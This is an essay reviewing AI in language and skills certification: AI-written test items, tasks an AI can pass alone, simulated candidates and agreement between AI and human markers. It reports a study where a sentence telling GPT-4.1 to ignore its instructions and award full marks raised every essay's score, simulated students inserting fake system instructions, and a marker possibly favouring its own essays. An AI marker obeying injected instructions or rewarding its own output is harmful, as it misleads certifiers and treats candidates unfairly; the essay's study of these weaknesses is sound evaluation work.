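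In Gui's sample task, candidates receive two academic texts and an AI summary of one of them with two planted factual errors. They correct the errors, then write a short argument that draws on both texts. Markers could score the writing, the error-finding and the use of the AI assistant separately. Banning AI makes candidates easy to compare but leaves out AI-assisted work, while unrestricted access favors candidates with the best tools. Gui's design is meant to avoid both problems, but nobody has validated it yet, and its limits on AI help may be artificial.

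Xi (2025), in *Revisiting communicative competence in the age of AI*, goes further and redefines communicative competence to include skill with AI, including prompting a tool, judging what it produces, and adapting the result to a purpose and a reader. According to Xi, of the Hong Kong Examinations and Assessment Authority, test makers can reject technology as irrelevant to language, accept basic computer skills because the test runs on a computer, allow limited aids such as spelling checkers, or make full use of AI tools part of what they measure. She favours the last in principle, and argues that tests of conventional skills alone will not select the students best able to cope at university.

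Xi is more cautious about high-stakes exams. Candidates have unequal access to AI and unequal practice with it, and automated markers would have to score skills they were not built to detect. Test companies also compete to offer the most convenient test, which gives them little reason to pay for the necessary research. She therefore recommends starting with low-stakes classroom assessment and local tests whose candidates have similar backgrounds. In high-stakes tests, she would give beginners no tools, intermediate candidates only editing tools, and advanced candidates generative tools as well. She also suggests that candidates first write without help and then revise with a standard, monitored tool, so that examiners can see both versions.

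Gui and Xi disagree mainly about what to do first. Xi begins by enlarging the definition of competence. Gui thinks certifiers can work out which claims their existing scores no longer support without waiting for specialists to settle a new definition. Gui also argues that the larger definition raises a fairness problem. Universities usually require English tests only from applicants who are not native speakers, so adding AI skills to those tests would make only those applicants prove they have them. This objection doesn't apply to the nursing council's exam, because every nurse takes it.

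The case for keeping an unaided test is strong in either view. People need to know English themselves to judge whether a translation is plausible or a revision has changed the meaning. A nurse needs it to notice that a drafted note has left out the word "not", and to understand patients in pain, who speak to the nurse directly. Xi's two-stage design would preserve evidence of unaided ability, because the candidate writes the first draft alone.

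The council could keep its present exam, describe the score as a measure of English without AI assistance, and add a separately scored task in which nurses correct a faulty draft. If it supplied an assistant for that task, it would have to find out how many marks the assistant could earn by itself. Gui's proposal also raises a difficulty. Comparing candidates fairly requires one fixed assistant, but hospitals will keep replacing theirs, so the exam's assistant would become outdated and the council would have to keep revising the task.

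### When the pool of questions changes

A test with thousands of AI-written questions can drift from its specification even if reviewers have approved every question in it. Suppose the council's specification calls for half of the simulated conversations to be routine exchanges and half to be misunderstandings, such as a relative who has confused two medicines. The council has a model write 500 of each. Reviewers accept 90% of the routine conversations but only 40% of the misunderstandings, which the model writes less convincingly. That leaves 450 routine conversations and 200 misunderstandings, so misunderstandings make up only 31% of the pool. Unless the software enforces the specification each time it assembles an exam, candidates will get too few misunderstandings.

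Statistical screening can also narrow the pool of questions. Test makers usually discard questions whose scores correlate poorly with scores on the rest of the test. If most of the exam tests reading, a good question about a phone call may be discarded because it measures something the other questions leave out.

Individual review also has gaps. Duolingo checks its reviewers' consistency by mixing training questions into their work, and it monitors how long they take, how often they agree and how many edits they make. These precautions are sensible, but Naismith and colleagues don't report how many generated questions the reviewers reject or rewrite, so outsiders can't judge how strict the review is.

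Cushing found a fault that reviewers could easily overlook. For one type of reading task, Duolingo had a model write several related passages and took the wrong answers for each passage from the sentences and titles of the others. In an example from the official guide, a man blows a fuse while rewiring his house, and the candidate has to choose the idea that appears in the passage. Only one option mentions a fuse. The others mention a fax machine, a remote control and extension cords, none of which appear in the text. The question is accurate, inoffensive and has exactly one right answer, but a candidate could get it right by matching a single word. Good wrong answers are usually based on mistakes that a careless reader would make.

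This criticism applies to the method Duolingo described in 2022 and used with GPT-3. Today's models are far stronger and could draft wrong answer options from likely misreadings. A certifier would still need to check those options, for instance by having volunteers answer after only glancing at the passage. If the volunteers did almost as well as people who had read it properly, the question would not be testing comprehension.

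The nursing council would need its own panel to check the pool, especially after the 2025 uproar over AI-assisted questions in California's bar examination. The panel should classify a random sample of the questions that candidates actually received. In a sample of 200 conversations, a true share of 31% would normally appear as 25% to 37%, clearly below the intended half.

### When the marker rewards something else

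Candidates earn marks only for what an AI marker detects, so the marker determines which parts of the competence count. Xi points out that, besides length, automated markers often rely on grammar and vocabulary, which tend to accompany harder skills such as organising an argument. If nurses learn that unusual words raise their marks, they will add them without writing clearer notes, and the same mark will gradually mean less. Keeping the same model version cannot prevent this, because the change is in how candidates write. A new version can also alter what earns marks.

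Experts can review marking criteria in the same way as they review questions, if the certifier discloses enough. Duolingo says that it judges the content of an answer partly on relevance, development and effect on the reader. As Cushing observed, its one example of an automated measure, the answer's similarity to the prompt, covers only relevance. Other measures may cover the rest, but outsiders can't tell. Gui adds that agreement with human examiners would not reveal an omission in the marking criteria, since the examiners and the software would both follow them.

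A language model that marks whole answers may have no list of features to inspect. The nursing panel could instead write pairs of notes that differ in one respect, and decide in advance which should score higher. Suppose a patient has already had her tablets. One note reads "She have taken the tablets", which is ungrammatical but clear. The other reads "She has to take the tablets", which is grammatical but could lead the next nurse to give her a second dose. Experienced nurses would mark the second note down much more heavily. If the AI marker gave the grammatical but misleading note the higher score in most such pairs, the council would know that the AI's marks reflected grammar more than safe communication.

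## Simulations of how much of a pass the AI can earn alone

If the nursing council gives candidates an AI assistant and asks them to correct a faulty handover note, it needs to know what score a nurse would get by pasting the note into the assistant and submitting the reply. Other certifiers of skill with AI need to know this about their own tests too. They include OpenAI (2025), which launched a course inside ChatGPT that ends in a certificate of "job-ready AI skills" as part of a plan to certify 10 million Americans by 2030, and Peh and colleagues, whose SIAA Standard is a test for employers.

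When calculators arrived, the main US survey of school mathematics sorted its questions by whether a calculator was useless, optional or necessary. A pupil with a calculator still has to work out what to calculate, whereas an AI assistant can often do the whole task.

### The AI floor

Peh and colleagues call a strategy cheap if it takes little effort and uses none of the skill that the task tests. The simplest is to paste the whole task into the AI and submit its reply. A candidate could also paste the task in pieces, or pass each new message to the AI as it arrives. The *AI floor* of a task, c, is the success rate of the best cheap strategy. If pasting the whole task passes 10% of the time, pasting it in pieces passes 25%, and no other cheap strategy does better, the floor is 0.25.

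Their model assumes that a candidate who can do the human part of the task passes, and that one who can't falls back on the best cheap strategy and passes with probability c. Let F be the chance that a candidate of a given ability can do the human part, which follows the two-parameter curve of item response theory. The chance of passing is then

$$P = F + (1 - F)c = c + (1 - c)F$$

The AI's chance of earning a pass alone sets a floor on the pass rate, as guessing does in the three-parameter model for multiple-choice questions. A blind guess among four options succeeds about a quarter of the time, but the AI's floor can be anywhere from 0 to 1. With a floor of 0.25, a nurse with an even chance of having the skill passes 62.5% of the time, and one without it passes 25% of the time. With a floor of 0.9, the figures are 95% and 90%, so a pass is almost no evidence of the nurse's skill.

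The floor also makes the test less precise. A question's Fisher information is the square of the slope of P, divided by P(1 − P). With no floor, the slope is aF(1 − F) and the information is a²F(1 − F). The floor squeezes the curve into the space between c and 1, which multiplies both the slope and the chance of failing by (1 − c). Substituting these gives

$$I = \frac{(1-c)^2 a^2 F^2 (1-F)^2}{P\,(1-c)(1-F)} = a^2 F(1-F) \times \frac{(1-c)F}{P}$$

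The last fraction is the share of the information that remains. For a candidate whose ability equals the question's difficulty, F is 1/2 and P is (1 + c)/2, so the share is (1 − c)/(1 + c). A floor of 0.25 leaves 60% of the information, so the test needs 1.67 times as many questions to be equally precise. A floor of 0.50 leaves a third, so the test needs three times as many. If twelve ten-minute tasks were enough without a floor, the test would grow from two hours to three hours and twenty minutes with a floor of 0.25, and to six hours with a floor of 0.50. The loss is greater for weaker candidates, and where F is 0.1, a floor of 0.50 leaves 9% of the information.

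### How many runs a certifier needs

Test makers normally estimate guessing rates from real candidates' answers. They can estimate an AI floor before any candidate sees the task by trying the low-effort strategies on the test's *pinned model*, a version that stays fixed until the certifier changes it.

If a task's floor were 0.10, the chance of 29 failures in a row would be 0.9 to the power of 29, or 4.7%. A certifier that sees no pass in 29 runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the floor is below 0.10. With 28 runs the chance would be 5.2%, which is slightly too high for that confidence level.

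| AI floor | Information kept at the task's own difficulty | Tasks needed to match 12 with no floor | Runs without a pass needed to show a lower floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 14 | 59 |
| 0.10 | 82% | 15 | 29 |
| 0.25 | 60% | 20 | 11 |
| 0.50 | 33% | 36 | 5 |

These numbers of runs apply to a single strategy. A certifier that tries several is more likely to be misled by chance. Under the correction Peh and colleagues recommend, three strategies would need 39 clean runs each to show a floor below 0.10. The certifier must also check that a careful user can get full marks, because a task that nobody can do also has a floor of zero.

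The SIAA Standard currently falls well short of this. It screens each question with five runs, and five failures show only that the floor is below 0.45. It acknowledges that the screen catches tasks the AI can easily do alone but does not show that the floor is low.

### What the simulations found

Peh and colleagues ran about 700 simulations of low-effort strategies between 24 and 30 October 2026, while designing the first 16 questions for their test and a ten-task entry check. They pasted the whole task into the AI in 326 runs and pasted it in pieces in 260. Most of the others were live tasks, in which new messages arrive as the candidate works. They also simulated a careful user 17 times.

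Many common ways of making a task harder did not affect the model's performance. It detected two conflicting figures in all 10 runs, and followed a rule written into the materials just as reliably. When the task supplied a faulty draft together with its source, the model corrected every error in all 15 runs. This is a weakness in the nursing council's task, because a nurse who has both the faulty note and the patient's chart could paste both into the model. Gui's sample task, in which candidates correct planted errors in a summary of a text they have been given, would have the same weakness if candidates could get round the limits on the assistant.

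Other tasks had a low floor only because the model tended to make a particular mistake, such as leaving in something a careful person would remove. These floors were unstable. On one task, the designers added six facts that made no difference to what a person had to do. The mistake then went from appearing in 9 runs in 10 to 4 in 10 when they pasted the whole task, but it still appeared every time when they pasted the task in pieces. A certifier that uses AI to write many versions of a task would therefore have to test each version. At 29 runs each, 500 versions would take 14,500 runs, and the certifier would need an accurate way to mark them all.

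A task is safer if candidates need information that arrives only after they first paste the task into the AI, or if they must take an action, such as stopping an automated process. A candidate who pastes everything in at the start will then fail no matter which model the test uses, though one who relays each new message may not. Under the SIAA Standard, candidates also lose access to the AI after some tasks and answer questions about the work they have just submitted.

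In November the team graded 155 plain copies, runs in which the candidate sends the AI's reply unchanged, across 12 questions. One reached the passing standard, on a question that the team has since revised. Another 85 reached the basic level below it, and 69 fell short of that level. One pass in 155 is a low rate, but there were only about 13 runs per question, and 13 failures on a question show only that plain copies pass it less than 21% of the time.

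The simulations also tested only the simplest strategy, plain copying. Ten of the 16 questions had held up against it through the work itself. When the team re-evaluated those ten against the strongest low-effort strategies it could find, only three held up in every condition. Three more were safe only against a candidate who pasted once, and the other four had to rely on the questions asked with the AI switched off.

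The paper's five authors have a commercial interest in the SIAA Standard, because their employer, the Straits Institute for Applied AI, is developing it for sale. Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, helped them design and run the simulations, marked the replies and drafted the paper. The simulations used one unnamed model, and the authors revised the questions until the questions held up against it, so they describe the results for the final versions as optimistic. Most conditions had only 5 or 10 runs. The authors have not released the transcripts, which contain live test questions, so outsiders can check the algebra but not the marking.

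### Do candidates either have the skill or copy?

Real people often copy from AI. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from a fictional boss about a business problem, and gave a random half of them an AI assistant. Of those who used it, 64% pasted AI text whole into their final answer. Another 34% used AI text in part, which the model of Peh and colleagues does not include.

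The formula predicts that the least skilled candidates gain most from the assistant, because copying adds c(1 − F) to a candidate's chance of passing. In Argentina, people with less education did gain more, 1.24 standard deviations against 0.83 for those with more education. But *Students’ Use of Generative AI Tools in Multiple Choice Exams*, a controlled experiment in a graduate statistics course, found higher scores with AI only among students who had prepared adequately. Perhaps the unprepared students could not tell when the AI was wrong, or did not know how to get a good answer from it.

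The Argentine experiment also provides the best evidence for asking questions with the AI switched off. Cruces and colleagues compared two groups who had asked the assistant for help with most of the task, one working quickly and the other more slowly. They did about equally well, scoring 1.97 and 1.88 standard deviations respectively above people who had worked quickly with little help. The researchers then removed the assistant and asked everyone about the problem they had just solved. The quick group now scored only 0.07 standard deviations above the same baseline, while the slower group scored 0.73 above it. People chose their own pace, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but an employer could not have told from the written answers alone which of them understood the problem.

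Denmark plans to try something similar in schools. Malay Mail (2025) reported a pilot, due to begin in 2026, in which pupils may use AI for an hour to prepare for an oral English exam and must then present in person to an examiner.

The model also assumes that skilled candidates always pass. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed the answers 667 people gave to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with an AI. They estimated that the AI led people from a right answer to a wrong one on 9% to 12% of questions, depending on which AI they used. If an assistant talked skilled nurses out of good answers a tenth of the time, even the best could pass at most 90% of tasks.

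A second dataset is a bigger problem for a test that reports a single ability. It covered 1,621 people, some of whom received written advice from an AI but could not ask it questions. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. Those who received advice also differed nearly as much in how readily they deferred to the AI as in their own judgement. If two nurses had equal judgement, the one who deferred more would do better with an accurate assistant and worse with an inaccurate one.

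Peh and colleagues accept that their assumption is a simplification, since real candidates mix strategies and sometimes fail tasks they could do. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) reports that students in a programming course that allowed AI pasted larger blocks of code but seemed to engage with the code as much as before. A candidate with a little skill might also spoil a good AI reply by editing it and score below someone who just copied it, so the curve would dip where the formula has it rising. Peh and colleagues propose a field study that would settle most of these questions by telling some people to copy, some to edit lightly and some to work carefully.

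### Has the certifier found the best way to cheat?

A certifier can simulate only the strategies it has thought of, so its estimate of what the AI can earn alone may be too low. Anthropic's hiring test for performance engineers, who make software run faster, shows how easily this can happen. About 1,000 candidates had taken the test by mid-2025, and they were allowed to use AI. Tristan Hume, who designed it, reports in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that by May 2025 more than half of them would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude. Hume replaced the test with a harder version, which Claude Opus 4.5 then passed in under an hour.

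The model stopped there because it had wrongly concluded that it could go no further. Hume told it what score was possible, and it found the trick it had missed. Within two hours it had matched the best human result, which came from someone who had relied heavily on an earlier Claude. Passing on a target score takes no engineering skill, so a candidate who had heard one from a friend could also give it to the model.

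Hume next designed a different problem, which looked safe until he gave the model a longer thinking budget and it solved that one too. A certifier that had run the model 29 times at the default setting would have declared the problem safe with great confidence. The statistical bound accounts for chance variation between runs, but not for strategies that nobody tried. Certifiers should therefore pay outsiders to look for low-effort strategies, much as ETS once invited people to trick its essay marker, and test those strategies at the highest settings that candidates can use. They would have to repeat this for each new model.

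### Simulated candidates and real ones

Researchers also use simulated candidates to test AI examiners. Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, built a typed exam in which one model interviews the student and a second, hidden from the student, grades. They tested it on 11 simulated students, six of whom tried tricks such as demanding the answers or inserting fake system instructions. After revisions, all 11 received the intended grade and the system passed all 619 automatic checks.

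The system then examined 11 real students in a course on AI. The transcripts showed that the follow-up questions needed work and that the grading had to credit only ideas that came from the student, not the interviewer. The simulated students had helped the designers find the faults they expected, but not all the faults that mattered with real people.

Weak candidates are particularly hard to simulate. Challen and Zilles found that a model playing a clueless student revealed knowledge from its training, so they invented a scientific procedure that the simulated students would not know. Peh and colleagues told a model to share too much private data or to check too much, but it mostly acted carefully. They concluded that planting a fault in otherwise good work is a better test.

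In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, assigned simulated people a level of collaboration skill and checked whether an AI marker recovered it. This is a good way to catch a marker that can't tell the levels apart. But Google's Gemini both played the people and marked them, so a match could partly reflect a shared idea of how a skilled collaborator talks.

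*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones on the same shopping tasks, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as the service agent. The agent succeeded with 31% of American customers on tasks where it had always failed with simulated ones, and with 39% on tasks where it had succeeded with simulated ones 60% of the time. Some of the gap between 0% and 31% is inevitable, because the researchers sorted the tasks by their simulated results, and extreme results tend to be less extreme when repeated. The simulated customers matched real ones least well for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, which should worry a council whose candidates speak many kinds of English.

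### A task that separates people need not predict good work

A simulation can show that a task separates careful users, who pass, from copiers, who fail. Only evidence about people's work can show whether those who pass do better work. If the council added a rule that every note must end with the ward number written backwards, and the assistant always forgot it, copiers would fail 29 times out of 29 and careful nurses would pass every time, even though the rule has nothing to do with patient safety.

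Peh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. In their own validity argument, simulations so far support only the scoring link and the placement of the pass mark. To support extrapolation, they would need to compare scores with supervisors' judgements of real work.

Screening tasks for a low floor can also make extrapolation harder, because it removes whatever the AI does well, which may be most of the job. Hume finally made a test that Claude could not beat, using puzzles in a tiny, unusual programming language, but he regretted losing the realism of the original. He reports that early scores correlate with the quality of candidates' past work, which no simulation could have shown. The nursing council would need its expert panel to compare the tasks that remain after screening with the work on the wards, because those tasks could leave out much of what nurses do.

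## Agreement between AI marks and human marks

Even if only nurses with the required English can do the council's tasks, the council still needs trustworthy marks for their written and spoken answers. The usual evidence for an AI marker is an agreement study, in which trained examiners and the AI mark the same answers and researchers compare the results. Such studies support the scoring link of the validity argument and have become very cheap. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026), a language model marked 781 school essays on nine criteria each for around $20.

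### Three measures of agreement

*Correlation* measures how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of the variation in one set that can be explained by a straight-line relationship with the other. Adding or subtracting the same number of points from every mark in one set does not change the correlation.

The *standardised mean difference* measures *severity*, a marker's systematic tendency to score lower than a reference. It is the AI's average mark minus the examiners' average, divided by the standard deviation of the marks. If the AI averages 58.5, the examiners average 60 and the standard deviation is 10, the result is −0.15.

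*Quadratically weighted kappa* compares the actual disagreement between the two sets with the disagreement that would arise if someone paired the marks at random. It squares each gap, so a gap of two marks counts four times as much as a gap of one. A kappa of 1 means identical marks and 0 means no better than random pairing. It works out as

$$\kappa = \frac{2\,r\,s_h s_a}{s_h^2 + s_a^2 + (m_h - m_a)^2}$$

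where r is the correlation, s the standard deviation and m the average, with h for the human marks and a for the AI's.

Suppose the pass mark is 60, the examiners' marks have an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and the AI marker always gives exactly 6 points less. The correlation between the two sets of marks is 1, but a nurse who got 62 from the examiners gets 56 from the AI and fails. If the marks follow a bell curve, about 23 in every 100 nurses fail this way, which is nearly half of those the examiners would have passed. The quadratic weighted kappa is lower than the correlation, but at 200/236, or 0.85, it still looks good. Of the three measures, only the standardised mean difference, at −0.6, clearly shows the problem.

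Two other invented markers show that none of the three measures is enough by itself:

| AI marker | Correlation | Kappa | Standardised mean difference | Passed by examiners, failed by AI (per 100) | Failed by examiners, passed by AI (per 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 6 points too low | 1.00 | 0.85 | −0.60 | 23 | 0 |
| Right on average, with random errors | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Halves every mark's distance from 60 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

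The marker with the lowest kappa gives 70 where an examiner gives 80, and 50 where an examiner gives 40, but it never changes whether a candidate passes. The council could use it safely, but a university that wanted nurses who scored at least 75 could not.

### The 2012 thresholds and later practice

David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and F. Jay Breyer, then at ETS, set out the best-known thresholds in *A framework for evaluation and use of automated scoring* (2012). They wanted a correlation and a kappa of at least 0.70, the point at which the AI's marks share about half their variation with the examiners'. The AI should agree with an examiner at most 0.10 less than two examiners agree with each other. The standardised mean difference between AI and human marks should be at most 0.15 overall and 0.10 within any group of candidates. The group limit matters because the overall difference can be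 small even when the differences for some groups are larger. *Investigating first-language bias* (2026) reports that an AI marker gave essays by speakers of European languages higher scores than essays by equally proficient speakers of East Asian languages.

The severe marker in the example would pass the correlation and kappa tests but fail the mean difference test. Even a limit of 0.15 standard deviations is loose for a certificate with a pass mark. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it allows the AI to mark 1.5 points too low on average, which would fail 6 nurses in every 100 whom the examiners would have passed. The council should therefore measure the difference close to the pass mark. If individual differences between the AI and an examiner have a standard deviation of 6 points, about 140 answers near 60 would be enough to estimate the average difference to within a point.

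ETS researchers still use the 2012 framework. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) reports an attempt to average the marks of GPT-4 and the older essay marker e-rater on Praxis, a test for people entering teacher training. The averages correlated with an examiner's marks at 0.75, above the framework's minimum of 0.70. But two examiners' marks correlated at 0.94, and the researchers rejected the combination because the drop was too large.

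Practice elsewhere is uneven. Duolingo's public explanation of its test's validity reports correlations but no figure for severity. The test provider LanguageCert published its comparison of AI and human marks as the first phase of a longer programme, warned readers not to treat it as definitive, and left fairness between groups to the third phase. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), on French tests, attributes minimal evaluation to the habit of ranking models on benchmarks, and also evaluates fairness, prediction error and links to linguistic features. *Argumentative essay assessment with LLMs* (Favero, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 studies from 2022 to 2025 and finds the field's methods and concepts underdeveloped.

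### Essays in Estonia

Estonia is moving its school-leaving exams onto computers. Karjus and colleagues used trial exams from spring 2024 to test whether language models could help mark them. Two examiners had marked each of 781 essays from year 9 and 764 from year 12, giving up to 3 points on each of nine criteria, for a maximum of 27. The models received the official criteria but no examples of marked essays.

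| Model | School year | Average difference from examiners (points) | Average size of error (points) | Totals within the examiners' range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9 | −3.66 | 4.24 | 46% |
| o4-mini | 9 | 0.00 | 2.68 | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | +1.71 | 2.94 | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | +4.68 | 4.97 | 36% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 12 | +1.73 | 3.35 | 55% |

The range in the last column is lenient. It runs from the sum of the two examiners' lower marks on each criterion to the sum of their higher marks, so it is usually wider than the gap between their totals. Even so, only between 36% and 68% of AI totals fell inside it, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the models were "always staying within the human score range".

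GPT-4.1 was 1.7 points too generous in year 9 and 4.7 points too generous in year 12. When the researchers told it to be stricter with the older pupils, the year 12 error fell only to 4.3 points. A certifier can correct a constant error by adding or subtracting points, but a correction based on the year 9 essays would have left most of the year 12 error. o4-mini had no overall bias, but its marks still differed from the examiners' average by 2.7 points on a typical essay.

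The researchers also added one sentence to each of 100 essays, telling GPT-4.1 to ignore its instructions and award full marks. Every essay's mark rose, by 6.4 points on average and by 16 in one case. The researchers had given the model no protection against this trick, and they expected human checks to catch it. Still, an agreement study on essays without such a sentence could not have revealed the weakness.

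In a further experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote 20 essays and gave 19 of them full marks. No examiner read these essays, so the high marks could reflect good writing or the model's preference for its own style.

### The same physics exam, two years apart

The Estonian study used models from 2024 and 2025, and figures like these go out of date quickly. Kortemeyer (2026), in *What a difference two years make*, used a new AI system to mark a thermodynamics exam from ETH Zurich and compared the marks with those from two earlier studies of the same scripts. The 252 students' handwritten answers included equations, calculations and diagrams, and teaching assistants had marked the scripts out of 69.5.

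In the study published in 2024, the AI's totals shared 46% of their variation with the assistants' totals, compared with 94% for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. The improvement was greatest on a question that asked for a diagram of an aircraft engine's cycle, where the shared variation rose from almost nothing to 80%. The older system turned drawings into written descriptions before marking them, whereas the new one read the original pages. The marking criteria also changed, so Kortemeyer does not attribute the improvement to the model alone.

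The new system still gave about 1.8 points more than the assistants, and the gap was nearly the same for weak and strong students. This is a mild real case of the nurses' problem, since the correlation was 0.97 despite the gap. Kortemeyer points out that a system that always awarded half the assistant's mark would correlate perfectly with the assistant's marks. Totals can also hide disagreements about the work. If an assistant credits the first two of four steps and the AI credits the last two, both award two points but disagree on every step.

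The system also flagged parts of scripts that a person should check. When Kortemeyer set these aside, 63% of the marking decisions remained with the AI, and the variation shared between AI and human marks rose to 98%. Nobody knows exactly how the model chose what to flag, and the 63% is a share of decisions, which doesn't measure the share of marking work.

### Duolingo's figures and a critical dissertation

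Duolingo reports correlations above 0.85 between its AI marks and those of trained raters. That is high, but correlation depends on who takes the test. If the raters' marks have a standard deviation of 10 points across all candidates, a correlation of 0.85 corresponds to random AI errors with a standard deviation of about 6.2 points. Among candidates whose marks vary half as much, such as university applicants near an entry requirement, the same errors would lower the correlation to 0.63. Equally accurate AI marking will therefore produce a higher correlation on a test taken by both beginners and fluent speakers than on one whose candidates are all close to the pass mark.

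*Fairness in the Age of Automation*, a November 2026 dissertation by Muñoz Sánchez at the University of Gothenburg, reached a less favourable conclusion. It examines systems that sort learners' essays, mostly in Swedish, into the levels of the Common European Framework, the scale that European language certificates use. The systems seemed to rely on features of learners' language rather than on irrelevant features, but they performed far below what any high-stakes use would require. Some of the underlying experiments, published in 2024, used BERT, a language model from 2018, so they are weak evidence of how well current models would mark.

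### Why generative models need more evidence

Casabianca and colleagues list the evidence that a certifier needs for three kinds of marker: human examiners, engines such as e-rater that combine measured features of an essay, and generative models that receive the answer with written instructions and return a mark. The list is longest for generative models.

| What the certifier has to show | Human examiners | Feature-based engine | Generative model |
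|---|---|---|---|
| Marks follow the criteria | Training, model answers and a qualifying test | A documented link between each feature and the criteria | Records of why it chose the model, how it worded the instructions and whether it trained the model further |
| Marks are consistent | Double-marking, and checks against answers with agreed marks | Comparison with examiners before and during use | The same comparison, plus re-marking of the same answers over time |
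| The marker attends to the right things | Examiners think aloud as they mark | Experts review features, weights and unusual answers | Experts review marks at every level, unusual answers and the model's stated reasons |
| Groups receive fair treatment | Agreement between examiners within each group | Comparison with examiners within each group, and a check on features that work differently between groups | The same comparison, plus known fairness results for the model and a report on its training data |

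e-rater learned to predict examiners' marks from features that people chose, so evidence about the examiners carries over to the engine. A model that receives only instructions has no such connection to examiners, and it has far too many parameters for anyone to inspect. It may also give the same answer different marks. Casabianca and colleagues set both GPT-4 and a version of Meta's Llama, which they had trained further, to the least random setting. Llama repeated its marks exactly and GPT-4 did not. The company that supplies a model online can also withdraw the version that the certifier tested.

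In their own trial, they ran GPT-4 on writing tasks from three ETS tests. GPT-4's kappa with examiners was 0.76 on the GRE, a test for graduate admissions, 0.67 on Praxis and 0.55 on TOEFL. The kappas for e-rater were 0.88, 0.84 and 0.60. On the GRE and Praxis, GPT-4 typically gave weak essays a point too many and the best essays a point too few. Experts judged its stated reasons accurate for 65% of the answers they reviewed. The team had no evidence on whether GPT-4 would give the same essay the same mark twice, or on differences between groups of test takers. It concluded that it would keep e-rater, which ETS owns. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the same evidence would be missing for a new one.

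### From one conversation to the next

The council can't tell from an accurate mark for one conversation how the nurse would do in another. Generalisability theory, a branch of psychometrics that Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed, provides a way to estimate how much of the variation in marks comes from each source. The council could apply it by giving 200 nurses two conversations each with the simulated patient and having the AI mark every conversation twice.

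Half the average squared difference between two markings of the same conversation estimates the variance from repeated marking, say 10. Half the average squared difference between one nurse's marks on two conversations estimates the variance from conversations and marking together, say 70. Conversations therefore contribute 60. If the total variance of the marks is 170, the remaining 100 comes from lasting differences between nurses. With c conversations, each marked k times, the *generalisability coefficient* is the nurses' share of the variance in the average mark:

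$$G = \frac{100}{100 + 60/c + 10/(ck)}$$

| Conversations | Markings of each | G | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.59 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.62 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.74 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.85 | 4.2 |

Marking one conversation ten times barely helps, because what the simulated patient happened to ask affects the mark much more than differences between markings do. The council would do better to spend its money on a second conversation. Here every nurse talks to a patient who improvises, so the 60 includes conversations that are harder. If all nurses had the same scripted conversations, that difficulty would affect them equally and so would not change how they compare.

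Repeated marking is also limited because averaging removes only errors that vary from run to run. The 2024 physics system marked each script ten times, and the researchers treated close agreement between the runs as a sign of confidence. But when the software had lost part of a diagram in transcription, the ten runs could agree closely on the wrong mark. Similarly, a marker that was always 6 points too low would have an excellent reliability coefficient.

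Different sittings use different questions, so Duolingo's best evidence on this link is that candidates' scores on separate sittings correlate at more than 0.90. For scores with a standard deviation of 10, this implies a standard error of about 3 points. The correlation would not reveal overly severe marking, which would lower scores on both sittings equally.

### Oral examinations run by AI

In an oral examination, the software affects the score both by choosing the questions and by marking the replies. An agreement study tests only the marking. If a simulated patient changes the subject before a nurse can explain a dose, an examiner who reads the transcript will agree with the AI that she didn't explain it. A trial with 11 students exposed this kind of fault in the follow-up questions of Challen and Zilles's typed exam, but a trial that small can't measure how much the fault changes scores.

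The council could instead ask each nurse to have two conversations with the AI and two with a human examiner, in random order. Scores from the two AI conversations might correlate at 0.6, and so might scores from the two human ones. If AI scores also correlate with human scores at 0.6, replacing the human has not changed which nurses do well. If that correlation is only 0.4, the two kinds of examination measure partly different things. The council would also need to compare average scores, since consistent marking of speech can still be lenient, as Karjus and colleagues note of an earlier study of oral exams that relied on speech recognition.

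Even this trial would miss some faults. Hurst (2026), in *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn't competence*, warns universities replacing essays with oral exams that marking fluency instead of understanding will penalise students who stammer. Duolingo's measure of fluency includes words per second. If human examiners apply a similar criterion, they and the AI will both mark down a nurse who stammers, so their marks will agree closely despite the fault.

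### When the examiners are wrong

All these studies treat human marks as the standard, although examiners often disagree. In Estonia's year 12 exam, a third examiner marks an essay if the first two differ by more than 30%. This happened with 5.5% of essays in 2023 and 8.5% in 2024. Of the 96 pupils who appealed in 2024, 60% got a higher mark. Pupils appeal when they expect a higher mark, so this figure does not apply to all essays, but it shows that many of the contested marks were too low. When an AI's mark differs from an examiner's, the AI's mark might therefore be the correct one.

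Disagreement between examiners also limits how well any AI can appear to do. If two examiners' marks correlate at 0.70 and their errors are random, a marker that always gave the true score would correlate with either examiner at only √0.70, or about 0.84. On TOEFL essays, Casabianca and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between GPT-4 and an examiner, against 0.70 between two examiners. The 0.79 is within this limit, but it came from just 123 essays. On a larger set of 339, GPT-4's marks correlated with the examiners' at only 0.61, so the higher figure is weak evidence that GPT-4 marks better than people.

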